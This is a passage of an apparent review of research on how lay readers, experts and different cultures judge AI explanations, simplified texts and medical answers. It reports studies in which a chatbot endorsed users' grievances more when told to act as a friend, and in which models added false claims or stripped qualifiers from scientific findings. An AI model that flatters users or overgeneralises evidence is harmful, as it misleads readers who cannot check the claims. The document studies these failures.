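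The writing task also showed that readers can pass jargon on to other readers, though in an exploratory analysis, 78% of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon left it out. New readers rated the explanations that kept the jargon almost a point higher than those written by people who had read a plain version. They did not rate the explanations that left it out detectably higher than the same plain-version group. The jargon may not account for the whole difference, because people who remember technical terms may also write better in general.

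The experiments covered only five phenomena, and they measured satisfaction, which is closer to acceptance than to a judgment of accuracy. Cruz and Lombrozo add that the readers were not necessarily irrational. Jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert, and someone who doesn't know a term may reasonably suppose that somebody else does. But that assumption is a problem if the lay reader is the judge and nobody else will check the explanation. AI systems can easily produce circular explanations that use jargon. For example, the explanation that a payment was blocked because "the anomaly score exceeded the threshold" is circular, since exceeding the threshold is what triggers a block. It leaves out what raised the score.

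Cruz and Lombrozo did not test experts, but Deena Weisberg and colleagues did in a 2008 study. They added irrelevant neuroscience to good and bad explanations of psychological findings. This made the bad explanations more satisfying to the general public and even to students who had learned the vocabulary in a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts.

### Rating supportive replies

For other kinds of text, researchers have compared the two groups directly. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one side described a personal problem and a person offered support. Three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, answered 21 questions about the replies. The experts agreed closely about visible behaviour, such as whether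 a reply gave practical advice, but much less about whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings.

Crowdworkers agreed only slightly more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed among themselves (the correlation was 0.17). If crowdworkers were simply less careful than experts, this correlation should have been stronger. They may have been responding to different features of the replies, although 21 questions are too few to be sure.

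In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. They distinguished between soothing, reframing and endorsing. If someone writes that a colleague ignored her on purpose, a soothing reply says that this must have hurt, a reframing reply suggests that he may not have seen her, and an endorsing reply agrees that he meant it. The model endorsed more and reframed less when the researchers told it to answer as a close friend than when they told it to answer as a therapist.

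Two raters with clinical training and 94 American adults then looked for these behaviours in a shared set of 60 replies. The experts agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them. The lay raters rarely reported endorsement when the experts agreed there was none. But when both experts found no soothing, the lay majority reported it 41% of the time. Lay raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, so helpfulness ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in endorsement.

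With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The experts agreed only moderately about endorsement. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with each other about it, but their average rating matched the experts' average about as well as the two experts matched each other. This suggests that the lay ratings contained some information about endorsement, although a single rating was unreliable. The lay raters were also judging replies to strangers, and people upset about their own situation may react differently.

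### Right and wrong medical answers

Medicine is a harder test because a wrong answer can hurt the reader. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a model several generations old, answer 150 questions from an online health service. Four physicians graded these answers for accuracy. The researchers then pooled 30 answers by doctors, 30 AI answers with high grades and 30 with low grades. Each of 96 lay readers saw ten at random, without knowing who had written them.

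The readers judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors'. When they imagined themselves as the patient, they were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors'.

The physicians' grades are less reliable than they seem, though. An answer counted as low-accuracy if, for instance, three physicians said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said yes. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy, while three of the original physicians rated the AI's answers significantly lower. The two groups were small and had different members, but some of the low grades may reflect distrust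 of AI. If so, the lay readers were less wrong than the headline result implies.

Patients do not always favour chatbots. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* compares chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. For general patient education, a panel of patients gave one of the two lowest trustworthiness ratings to about 22% of the replies from each source. For medical decisions, they gave those ratings to 49% of the chatbot's replies and 7% of the physicians'. The ratings don't show whether the patients distrusted the right replies, but they do show that lay readers can sometimes distinguish sharply between sources.

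People with more expertise do not always find more errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of medication advice, had a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert check the same 70 chatbot answers for factual mistakes. The beginner found mistakes in 32 answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. With only one person at each level, the advanced evaluator's lower count may reflect that person rather than their level of expertise. All three preferred the physicians' answers almost every time, even though they disagreed about which chatbot answers contained errors.

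### Familiarity with AI

Knowing about AI could help a judge who doesn't know the subject. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The analysis covered 283 participants, none of whom reported a job that made them an expert in student support. For each case, they saw a student's grades, family background and finances, made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only its suggestion. Others also saw an explanation of which details had mattered most, given as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

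The cases to look at are those in which the AI disagreed with the participant. Among people who read text explanations, this is how often they switched to the AI's answer:

| Participants | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

Text explanations persuaded inexperienced participants almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced participants were harder to persuade in both cases, so they also rejected about half of the AI's correct suggestions. They were somewhat better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, with a gap of 14 percentage points between how often each kind persuaded them, compared with 3 for inexperienced participants. But this advantage disappeared with bar charts, where experienced participants switched 59% of the time when the AI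 was wrong and 53% when it was right.

Spillner and colleagues found a statistically significant link between AI experience and resistance to text explanations. But their comparison of right and wrong suggestions is descriptive and includes only four cases in which the AI was wrong. Their data can't show whether experienced people read the explanations better or just distrusted AI more.

Many participants hardly read the explanations. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. A judge who already agrees with an AI's conclusion may approve its explanation without reading it, regardless of expertise.

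### Why experts can be poor readers

Experts can't easily set aside what they know when they read an explanation. Suppose an explanation of DNA repair mentions "base excision repair" but leaves out the steps. A lay reader assumes that the term covers them, while a molecular biologist can fill them in from memory. She may then credit the explanation with steps that she supplied herself. The neuroscientists in Weisberg's study did not make this mistake, but they had been asked to judge the quality of short explanations. An expert checking her fortieth AI summary of the day may be less alert.

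Experts may also remember less than they think. Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil reported in 2016 that people overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject. They discovered the limits of their understanding only when they tried to write a full explanation. Fisher and Keil's explanation was that people did not notice how much detail they had forgotten. An expert who thinks she can fill a gap may therefore be wrong.

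Experts also struggle to predict what other people will understand. In 1989, the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber gave the name "curse of knowledge" to the difficulty people have ignoring what they know when they predict the judgments of people who don't know it. In 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of famous songs on a table. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to recognise half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. An expert asked whether an AI's explanation would be clear to a patient is in a similar position to the tappers.

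People who know what helps them understand something can still misjudge what helps others. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found that trainee electricians at first learned better from wiring diagrams that included explanatory text. As they gained experience, the same trainees did better with the diagram alone, because the text had become a distraction. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. An expert judge might therefore mark an explanation down for including sentences that a beginner needs.

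Expertise in a task doesn't guarantee skill at explaining it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to reply to children's arithmetic mistakes. Some first read a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with expert tutors. Others read a guide that GPT-4o had written from novices' and experts' replies to the same mistakes. The AI's guide brought the beginners' replies closer to the experts' standard than the guide based on interviews did. Cho, Funk and colleagues conclude that the experts knew more than they could put into words.

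GPT-4o also scored the replies and might have favoured advice from the same model, although the researchers compared its scores with those of eight human tutors on a sample of 40. In the circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues, by contrast, people learned no more from AI-written explanations than from teaching themselves. The guide's advantage may depend on the model having examples of expert behaviour to work from. Cho and colleagues tested experts as explainers, not as judges, but an expert who can't say what makes a reply good will also have trouble writing criteria for other judges to apply.

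### Concepts that only grandmasters can test

Despite these weaknesses, only experts can test some explanations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They searched its internal activations for patterns that corresponded to concepts, meaning consistent ideas behind its moves. They kept the concepts that another AI could learn from and that did not already appear in human games.

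The researchers explained each concept without words, using chess positions in which that concept determined AlphaZero's move. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions as puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles, and all four did better after studying the solutions.

This tests comprehension on new cases, but with only four players, some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. A "correct" answer was the move AlphaZero would play, so improvement could show that the grandmasters had learned to predict its moves, but not, by itself, that those moves were best or that the grandmasters understood the reasons for them.

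A club player could not have taken the grandmasters' place, because although he could compare a grandmaster's answer with AlphaZero's, he could not tell whether a surprising piece sacrifice was based on a deep idea or was a mistake. He could partly check the move himself by playing the position out against another strong program and seeing who won. A patient reading an AI's explanation of a diagnosis has no comparable way to check it.

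## Reading level and what simplification does to accuracy

A patient has to read an AI's explanation of her diagnosis before she can judge it, and many adults would find the reading difficult. The 2023 Survey of Adult Skills tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and regions, most of them in the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. In the United States, 28% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, up from 19% in 2017, according to *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024), a release from NCES, the government's education statistics agency. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* gives an average of 27% for people aged 25 to 64. The share was below 20% in Finland, Japan, Norway and Sweden, and 40% or more in Chile, Poland and Portugal.

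A Level 1 reader can find a piece of information in a short text, such as the dose on a medicine label. Level 2 tasks include combining information from several sources and finding information in a long text that contains distractions. Someone at Level 1 would therefore probably struggle with a page-long comparison of two treatments, even if she knew every word in it. The problem is less common among adults with a degree or similar qualification, but 13% of them still fall short of Level 2.

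Numeracy is a separate skill with its own scale. In the US, 34% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in numeracy. The OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* counts everyone who scored that low in literacy or numeracy, so its figures are not literacy rates. They range from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile, with the US at 37%. A low score can also reflect the language of the test. The survey estimated scores for people who didn't speak the language well enough to take part, and 31% of them had a post-secondary qualification.

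Literacy is also different from subject knowledge. A heating engineer who reads slowly would still catch the mistake about 3 bar if someone read the AI's answer aloud to her, while a literature professor could read the answer in seconds and miss the mistake.

### Readability formulas

Writers often use a formula to estimate how hard a text is to read. The usual choice in research on plain-language summaries, which retell scientific papers for the public, is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level. J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues developed it for the US Navy in 1975. It estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

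grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A text with 20-word sentences and 1.5 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59 ≈ 9.9. If the writer cuts the sentences to 10 words, the score falls to 6.0, even though the text explains no additional ideas.

Punctuation alone can greatly change a reading-level score. The true report about the vaccine fridge, "The probe output latched at its last valid sample; actual temperature unknown," has 12 words and 21 syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9.7. Replacing the semicolon with a full stop lowers the grade to 7.4, but a child still won't know what "latched" means.

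*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 science summaries were to read. Flesch-Kincaid had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best formula, Dale-Chall, which considers word familiarity, reached 0.37. Readers rated one summary about a lung disease 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" raised its grade level, even though the summary helped readers by explaining that this is a very serious lung disease.

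With only 60 summaries, the true correlation for Flesch-Kincaid could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.4. The ratings also measure how easy a text felt to read, which is closer to readers' sense that they understood it than to their comprehension as measured by a test.

### Testing readers with questions

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Google that tested comprehension directly in 4,563 people. The researchers used Google's Gemini to simplify 31 short texts from six subject areas. Participants read the originals, the simplified versions or both, and answered two five-option questions about each text. The researchers excluded anyone with a background in the subject.

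When people could look back at the text, those with the original answered 44.3% of the questions correctly and those with the simplified version 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. The gain was 14.6 points for medical research papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. Since the overall gain was only 3.9 points, the other two subjects, biology and literature, must have averaged no gain or a small loss, even though simplification made people more confident of their answers in both.

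Medical papers may have gained most because they contain many terms that a few words can explain. The largest improvement on any question, 38 points, was on one about a lung disease. The original mentioned "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma", while Gemini's version said that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs. A contract can be hard to follow for other reasons, such as how its clauses depend on each other. Readers of the simplified texts still got more than half the questions wrong, but the participants were paid survey-takers who may have rushed, which would lower the scores for both versions.

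Simplified texts can also differ in quality without readers noticing. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared human-written summaries of 50 biomedical papers with six GPT-4 versions of each. The 150 readers, who had no medical training, gave the two kinds similar ratings for simplicity, coherence and agreement with the source, but answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Three readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, scored the GPT-4 summaries as easier. A developer relying on those formulas would therefore have chosen the summaries that readers understood less well.

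The study doesn't explain why people learned more from the human-written summaries. Every version of a summary came with the same three questions, so readers of a version that left out an answer would have scored lower however clearly it was written. Readers also did better with summaries they thought gave enough background, although this is only a correlation. People who described themselves as experts on a topic did worst, perhaps because they spent less time on the task. Only 21% of them got all three questions right, compared with 53% of those who had never come across the topic.

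Neuroscience News, however, reports a study by David Markowitz in which people understood science better from GPT-4's summaries than from human-written ones. The result probably depends on how good the human writers are and what the comprehension questions cover.

Many studies don't test comprehension. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, a review of 28 studies of AI-simplified radiology reports, describes higher clarity ratings and more confident patients. Neither is good evidence that the patients understood their scans, given the results from Guidroz and Guo.

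### Summaries written for one reader

If readers differ so much, an AI could write a separate summary for each of them. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 people without medical training. Each person first read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot questions, and it then wrote a summary based on the conversation. Average comprehension scores rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personalised ones. With the personalised summaries, 27 participants did better and 13 did worse.

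Personalisation may not explain the better comprehension, because everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped, and people may have learned from the chat itself. Participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, but these ratings had almost no correlation with how much they understood. In Guo's study, by contrast, higher ratings went with slightly better comprehension.

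Chan and colleagues then measured how personalisation affected accuracy by comparing summaries that five models wrote with and without a profile of the reader. The source supported 97.6% of GPT-5.2's simplified claims when there was no profile, and 92.3% when the profile was a first-person life story. The models also added their own explanations, and the share of GPT-5.2's explanations that a checker could confirm from other medical papers fell from 64.2% to 48.8%. The checker was also GPT-5.2 and had only five extracts to work from, so many of the unconfirmed explanations may have been true.

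### Added explanations

A writer can simplify a text by explaining things or by leaving them out. Explaining can add something false, and leaving things out can remove a condition that a claim depends on. *Translating Legalese (2023)*, which tested simplified court opinions on readers, calls this a "precision-accessibility trade-off".

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FactPICO*, documented both problems in models that are now several generations old. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca each wrote plain summaries of 115 clinical trials, and two senior medical students checked them. Alpaca mostly copied from the original, barely changed the reading level, and made 8 false additions. GPT-4 and Llama-2 rephrased the text, lowered its Flesch-Kincaid score by nearly three grades, and made 53 and 57 false additions, respectively.

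One trial tested whether the drug raloxifene protects diabetic rats from weak bones. In Llama-2's version, this question became a claim that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". But many of the additions were correct and useful, such as the explanation that third molars are wisdom teeth. Accuracy also didn't depend only on how much the text was simplified. GPT-4 and Llama-2 simplified it by about the same amount, but GPT-4's descriptions of the trials were more accurate, with an average rating of 3.33 out of 4 compared with 3.00 for Llama-2's.

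An automatic check of a summary against its source can't easily separate useful additions from false ones. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* describes a check that found unsupported content in human experts' plain-language summaries at a rate of 40.6%, compared with 9.6% for AI-written scientific summaries. The two sets of summaries came from different collections, but the paper suggests that the experts' rate was high because they had added context to help lay readers. Training an AI to pass such a check would discourage it from adding explanations that aren't in the source.

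### Missing qualifiers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied what models leave out by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three signs of a broad conclusion: describing a whole category of people without saying how many, using the present tense instead of reporting what happened in the study, and recommending an action.

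In one trial, patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis developed more blood clots within 90 days if they took aspirin than if they took enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 left out the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis, and wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, contained a broad conclusion.

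| Text | Model asked for a summary | Model also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them generalise more. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 40%, twice that of the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the result does not show that there was no difference. The researchers also compared the models' summaries with journal summaries written by medical experts for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI-written summaries.

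A broad conclusion such as "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" may well be true in general, but the trial alone doesn't establish it. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages don't describe current systems. Peters and Chin-Yee also asked for summaries rather than plain language, so they measured the effect of shortening a text more than of simplifying it.

Developers sometimes decide explicitly how much accuracy to give up for clarity. Guidroz and colleagues refined their instructions to Gemini over 824 rounds, using a score that combined the two. One model rated the readability of each rewritten text from 1 to 10. Another looked for errors and gave each a penalty, such as 2 for a missing claim and 4 for an invented fact, which the researchers had set by their own judgement of how serious each kind of error was. They divided the total penalty by 10 and subtracted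 it from the readability rating, so an invented fact lowered the score by 0.4 points, less than a one-point rise in readability would add.

Gemini's version of the passage with the 38-point gain contains a mistake. The original calls the lung disease "increasingly recognized", while Gemini describes it as "becoming more common". Doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it. A reader could answer the question about the lungs correctly and still wrongly believe that the disease is becoming more common.

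### Can anything accurate be said simply?

Some people believe that anything true can be said simply, and that a writer who can't do so hasn't understood the subject. The physicist Richard Feynman once promised a colleague a first-year lecture on why particles with half-integer spin behave as they do. A few days later he admitted he couldn't write it, and concluded that physicists didn't really understand it.

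One argument for the claim is that every technical term has a definition, so a writer can keep replacing terms with their definitions until only ordinary words remain. Randall Munroe did something similar in *Thing Explainer* (2015), which describes complicated machines using only the thousand most common English words.

The summary of the drug trial makes a good test. "There was no statistically significant difference in relapses between the drug and the placebo" scores 13.5 on Flesch-Kincaid, which is university level. Here is a version in everyday words:

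"If the drug did nothing, a gap this big or bigger would turn up by luck about once in five such trials."

This scores 6.9 and is accurate. It also gives the actual probability, which the original left out. But many readers will take it to mean that the drug has a four in five chance of working. That doesn't follow, because the sentence describes what would happen if the drug did nothing, not how likely the drug is to work. Trained researchers make the same mistake with the technical wording. Everyday words are easier to understand, but the reader still has to follow unfamiliar reasoning.

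Replacing terms with definitions also makes a text longer. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) measured this with ten research papers. They split extracts from each paper into separate points of information and counted how many remained in simpler versions.

| Version | Average length in words | Points kept |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the paper | 483 | 100% |
| Science writer, for a high-school student | 359 | 48% |
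| GPT-3, free to leave things out | 259 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5, told to explain everything | 1,005 | 98% |

Plain-language versions could keep nearly all the content, but only by doubling the length. On a five-point scale, readers who had never heard of a topic rated the science writer's short version about 1.5 points easier to read than the extracts, and GPT-3.5's long version only about 0.4 points easier. The two results come from different experiments, but they suggest that the extra length cancelled much of the benefit of simpler language. Readers who knew more about the topic found the long version no easier than the extracts.

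The claim is therefore more plausible if "simply" means only "in ordinary words" than if it also means "briefly". A Level 1 reader can find information in a short text but not in a long one, so replacing five hundred hard words with a thousand easy ones may not help them.

### Explanations in layers

A common answer is to write the explanation in layers. A short plain statement comes first, and readers who want more can open a fuller version underneath. For the vaccine fridge, the layers might be:

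1. "Do not use these vaccines until someone has checked them."
2. "The thermometer got stuck during the night, so we don't know how warm the fridge became."
3. "The probe output latched at its last valid sample; actual temperature unknown."

The child can act on the first layer, the nurse can use the second to decide what to do, and the engineer can use the third to start looking for the fault. All three layers are true, and none of the three readers has to read a thousand words.

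Layers only help if people open them when they need to. August and colleagues presented their summaries as five closed sections that readers could click open. People skipped about one section in every nine summaries in the first experiment and nearly one per summary in the second. In both experiments, readers who knew a topic well skipped more sections of the simplest versions. The section on a study's limitations accounted for 25% of all skipped sections, slightly more than the 20% expected if people skipped at random. These readers were paid to take part, and someone reading on a phone between appointments may well skip more. A qualifier that changes what a reader should do therefore belongs in the first layer.

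Layers also create a problem for oversight, because different judges may approve different texts. Suppose the AI had written "The vaccines have gone bad" as its first layer. The child would understand and accept it, and the engineer, who reads only the third layer, would find that layer accurate. But the first layer would claim more than anyone knows. To catch this, someone who understands the third layer has to compare it with the first.

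## Culture and language

Two people who read equally well and know equally little about medicine can still judge an explanation differently because of where they grew up or which language they are reading. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, define culture as the attitudes, values, beliefs and behaviours that a group shares and passes from one generation to the next. The group need not be a nation. Asked what culture meant to them in a global survey, *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), a respondent in Nigeria listed language, dress and food, while one in Japan described the character and tastes that grow out of a place's history.

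Suppose someone with low blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can fast for Shivratri, a Hindu festival. It replies, "Don't fast. Going all day without food or water could lower your blood pressure further, and you may faint." Culture and language could affect her verdict on this in three ways:

- **Preference.** She may want a different kind of explanation, such as one that considers what her family expects of her. She understands the reply but finds it unsatisfying.
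- **Background facts.** Many people who keep this fast drink water and milk and eat fruit. If she is one of them, she knows that the reply rests on a wrong assumption. A doctor who has never heard of the festival may not notice.
- **Language.** She may be reading a translation or a second language. If the reply said that a strict fast will "eventually" make her faint, a German speaker could take this to mean "possibly", because that is what the German word *eventuell* means.

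When a reader rejects an AI's reply about a fast, her verdict is good evidence that the reply is inaccurate if it rests on her knowledge of how people keep the fast, but no evidence if she rejects the reply because she dislikes its style.

### Inner states and outside circumstances

Psychologists have studied differences in preference mainly by asking people to explain each other's behaviour. If a man robs a bank, an internalist explanation might be his greed or his beliefs, while an externalist one might be that he had lost his job. Peters and Carman cite studies, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, in which Americans leaned towards internalist explanations, while people in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China leaned towards externalist ones, such as social norms, economic hardship or the difficulty of a task. In one of the best-known studies, from 1984, Joan Miller asked people in Chicago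 and in Mysore, India, to explain the behaviour of people they knew. Young children in the two cities gave similar explanations, and the difference appeared with age, which suggests that people learn it.

Most explanations of AI decisions are internalist, in that they describe what the system "thinks" or which factors it weighed. Peters and Carman took four examples from published experiments and wrote a possible externalist version of each. Three of the pairs, partly paraphrased, are:

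| System | Internalist | Externalist |
|---|---|---|
| Wiski, which recommends exercises to students | "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" | "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!" |
| ShapeBot, which labels what it is shown | It "knows" the label because it "realizes" that certain factors are present | Its task is to give this label when those factors are present |
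| A system that predicts from past cases | It has a stated level of confidence in the answer, based on similar cases | The answer will be correct, because its task is to find the likeliest result from similar cases |

Peters and Carman suggest that many people in collectivist cultures, which tend to see people as interdependent, may find internalist explanations unsatisfying and trust them less. AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024) points out that people may then distrust a correct medical diagnosis. Peters and Carman present their claim as a prediction because they knew of no experiment that had tested it.

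Such an experiment would need better pairs, because these differ in content as well as style. The externalist version of Wiski's explanation makes a claim about other students. If Wiski never looked at their records, the claim is false, even if it suits the reader. The externalist version of the prediction omits the confidence level and states that the answer will be correct. Someone who preferred the internalist version might just want to know how sure the system was. A developer who adapts explanations to different cultures would therefore have to check the accuracy of each version separately.

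Adapting the tone can cause a similar problem. Peters and Carman review research in which Western participants preferred direct advice from a robot, such as "Drink water", while East Asian participants preferred something like "Drinking water may alleviate headaches." The "may" is meant to be polite, but a reader used to direct advice could take it as doubt about the evidence.

### Countries are poor stand-ins for cultures

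Peters and Carman warn that dividing people into individualists and collectivists risks stereotyping them, especially when only their country is known. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored countries on their answers to the World Values Survey, with higher scores meaning more individualist. India scored 2.08 and Germany 3.38, but Japan, which many people think of as collectivist, scored 4.07. Japanese respondents were relatively accepting of divorce and not very religious. Three AI models nevertheless gave advice that treated Japan as more collectivist than these answers implied. The survey doesn't refute the psychological studies, because it measures values rather than how people explain behaviour, but it does make nationality a weak guide to the explanation a particular Japanese reader would want.

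How humanlike people consider an AI varies by country, though not neatly between East and West. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), a ten-country study, found that people in Japan, South Korea, the United States and Germany saw an AI as less humanlike than people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil did. This difference could affect how readers interpret a phrase such as "Wiski thinks". An earlier study that Peters and Carman cite found, by contrast, that Western participants put more emphasis on an AI's likeness to humans.

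Some of the psychological effects may also be smaller than the original studies implied. Many Labs 2, a 2018 replication project, tried to replicate 28 findings with about 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories. Only 15 showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. Results differed little between more and less Western samples.

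One of the 28 findings tested in Many Labs 2 concerned the tendency to explain behaviour by inner states. Participants read an essay that a student had been told to write, and guessed what he really believed. In the original 2002 study, Americans were readier than Japanese participants to assume that he believed what he had written. In Many Labs 2, participants as a whole made this assumption strongly, which suggests that cultures differ in degree. This evidence is not conclusive, because many participants were university students, who may differ less between countries than other people do, and few of the 28 findings were about culture.

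Even a large, reliable difference in preference would not show that readers understand one kind of explanation better. Someone in Mysore might prefer the externalist explanation and still predict the system's next decision equally well from either kind.

### Who takes part in the research

Peters and Carman then checked whether researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops ways to explain AI decisions, had considered any of this. They reviewed 206 studies from 2012 to mid-2022 in which people responded to AI explanations. None compared how people from different cultures responded to internalist and externalist explanations. Only 3.4% considered explanations that cited factors such as social rules, context or social functions.

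Peters and Carman found no sign in 93.7% of the papers that the researchers were aware that cultural differences might limit their results. Nearly half the papers (48.1%) did not give the participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 81.3% had participants only from countries that psychologists call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. About 12% of the world's population lives in these countries. The United States appeared in 53 papers, India in four and Japan in two.

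Peters and Carman found that 75 of the 107 papers drew at least one conclusion about "users" or "people" in general, and 63 of those 75 had tested only Western participants. The claims may still be true, since some facts about how people read explanations probably hold everywhere. The complaint is that the papers gave no reason to think so. The review covered only papers in English, so it may have missed relevant work, particularly from China.

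Much of the evidence about lay readers has the same limit. The people who read too much into Xuan and colleagues' charts all lived in the United Kingdom, and the lay raters who missed endorsement in Chi and colleagues' study were all American. Nobody has shown that readers in Lagos or Jakarta would make the same mistakes at the same rate.

Later work has not filled the gap. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024), a review of studies in which systems explained their recommendations, found that 3,381 participants came from the United States, almost as many as from the next eight countries combined. Few of the studies reported participants' cultural background. In March 2026, the Worldwide Universities Network described a project on whether explanations help ordinary users in different cultures decide when to trust AI, but its researchers were still designing the study.

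### Checklists that need background knowledge

Judges who have written criteria still need background knowledge. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The groups discussed pictures of objects that mattered to them, such as the guide cane that blind people use to detect obstacles. The researchers turned the features that participants agreed on into a rubric, a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. An image had to meet every criterion to pass. Judges of written explanations often use rubrics too, although a picture is easier to check against a list than an argument is.

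For each object, a researcher who had run the workshops applied the rubric to 50 new AI-generated images. A colleague who had not met the participants then applied it to the same images. The last column of the table shows how often the colleague would have matched the first researcher by rejecting every image.

| Object | Images the first researcher passed | Actual agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
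|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement was lowest for the guide cane, at 64%, but the 88% for the braille notetaker is no more impressive. Most of the images were so poor that two people could agree about them even if they read the rubric differently. A colleague who rejected every image without looking would have agreed more often than 88% of the time.

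Some disagreements came from loose wording. One criterion required a cane to have "sections that are a white color". The researcher meant any white section, but the colleague thought it meant at least two. Other disagreements came from missing background. The rubric for the saree, a white garment with a gold border, ruled out "heavy embellishments". The colleague thought this banned all embellishment, but the workshop participants had accepted a patterned border and objected only to extra decoration on the rest of the cloth. The two raters agreed on this criterion 58% of the time. Each object had one pair of raters, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much of the problem was cultural. A woman from Kerala who had missed the workshop might also have misread the rule.

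Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o write rubrics without help from the communities. Its rubric for the guide cane required a red band near the bottom. In the British workshops, the researchers learned that red tape on a cane often signals that its user is deaf as well as blind. In the United States, however, many ordinary white canes have a red lower section. An American mobility instructor, though an expert on canes, could therefore approve a description that would mislead people in Britain.

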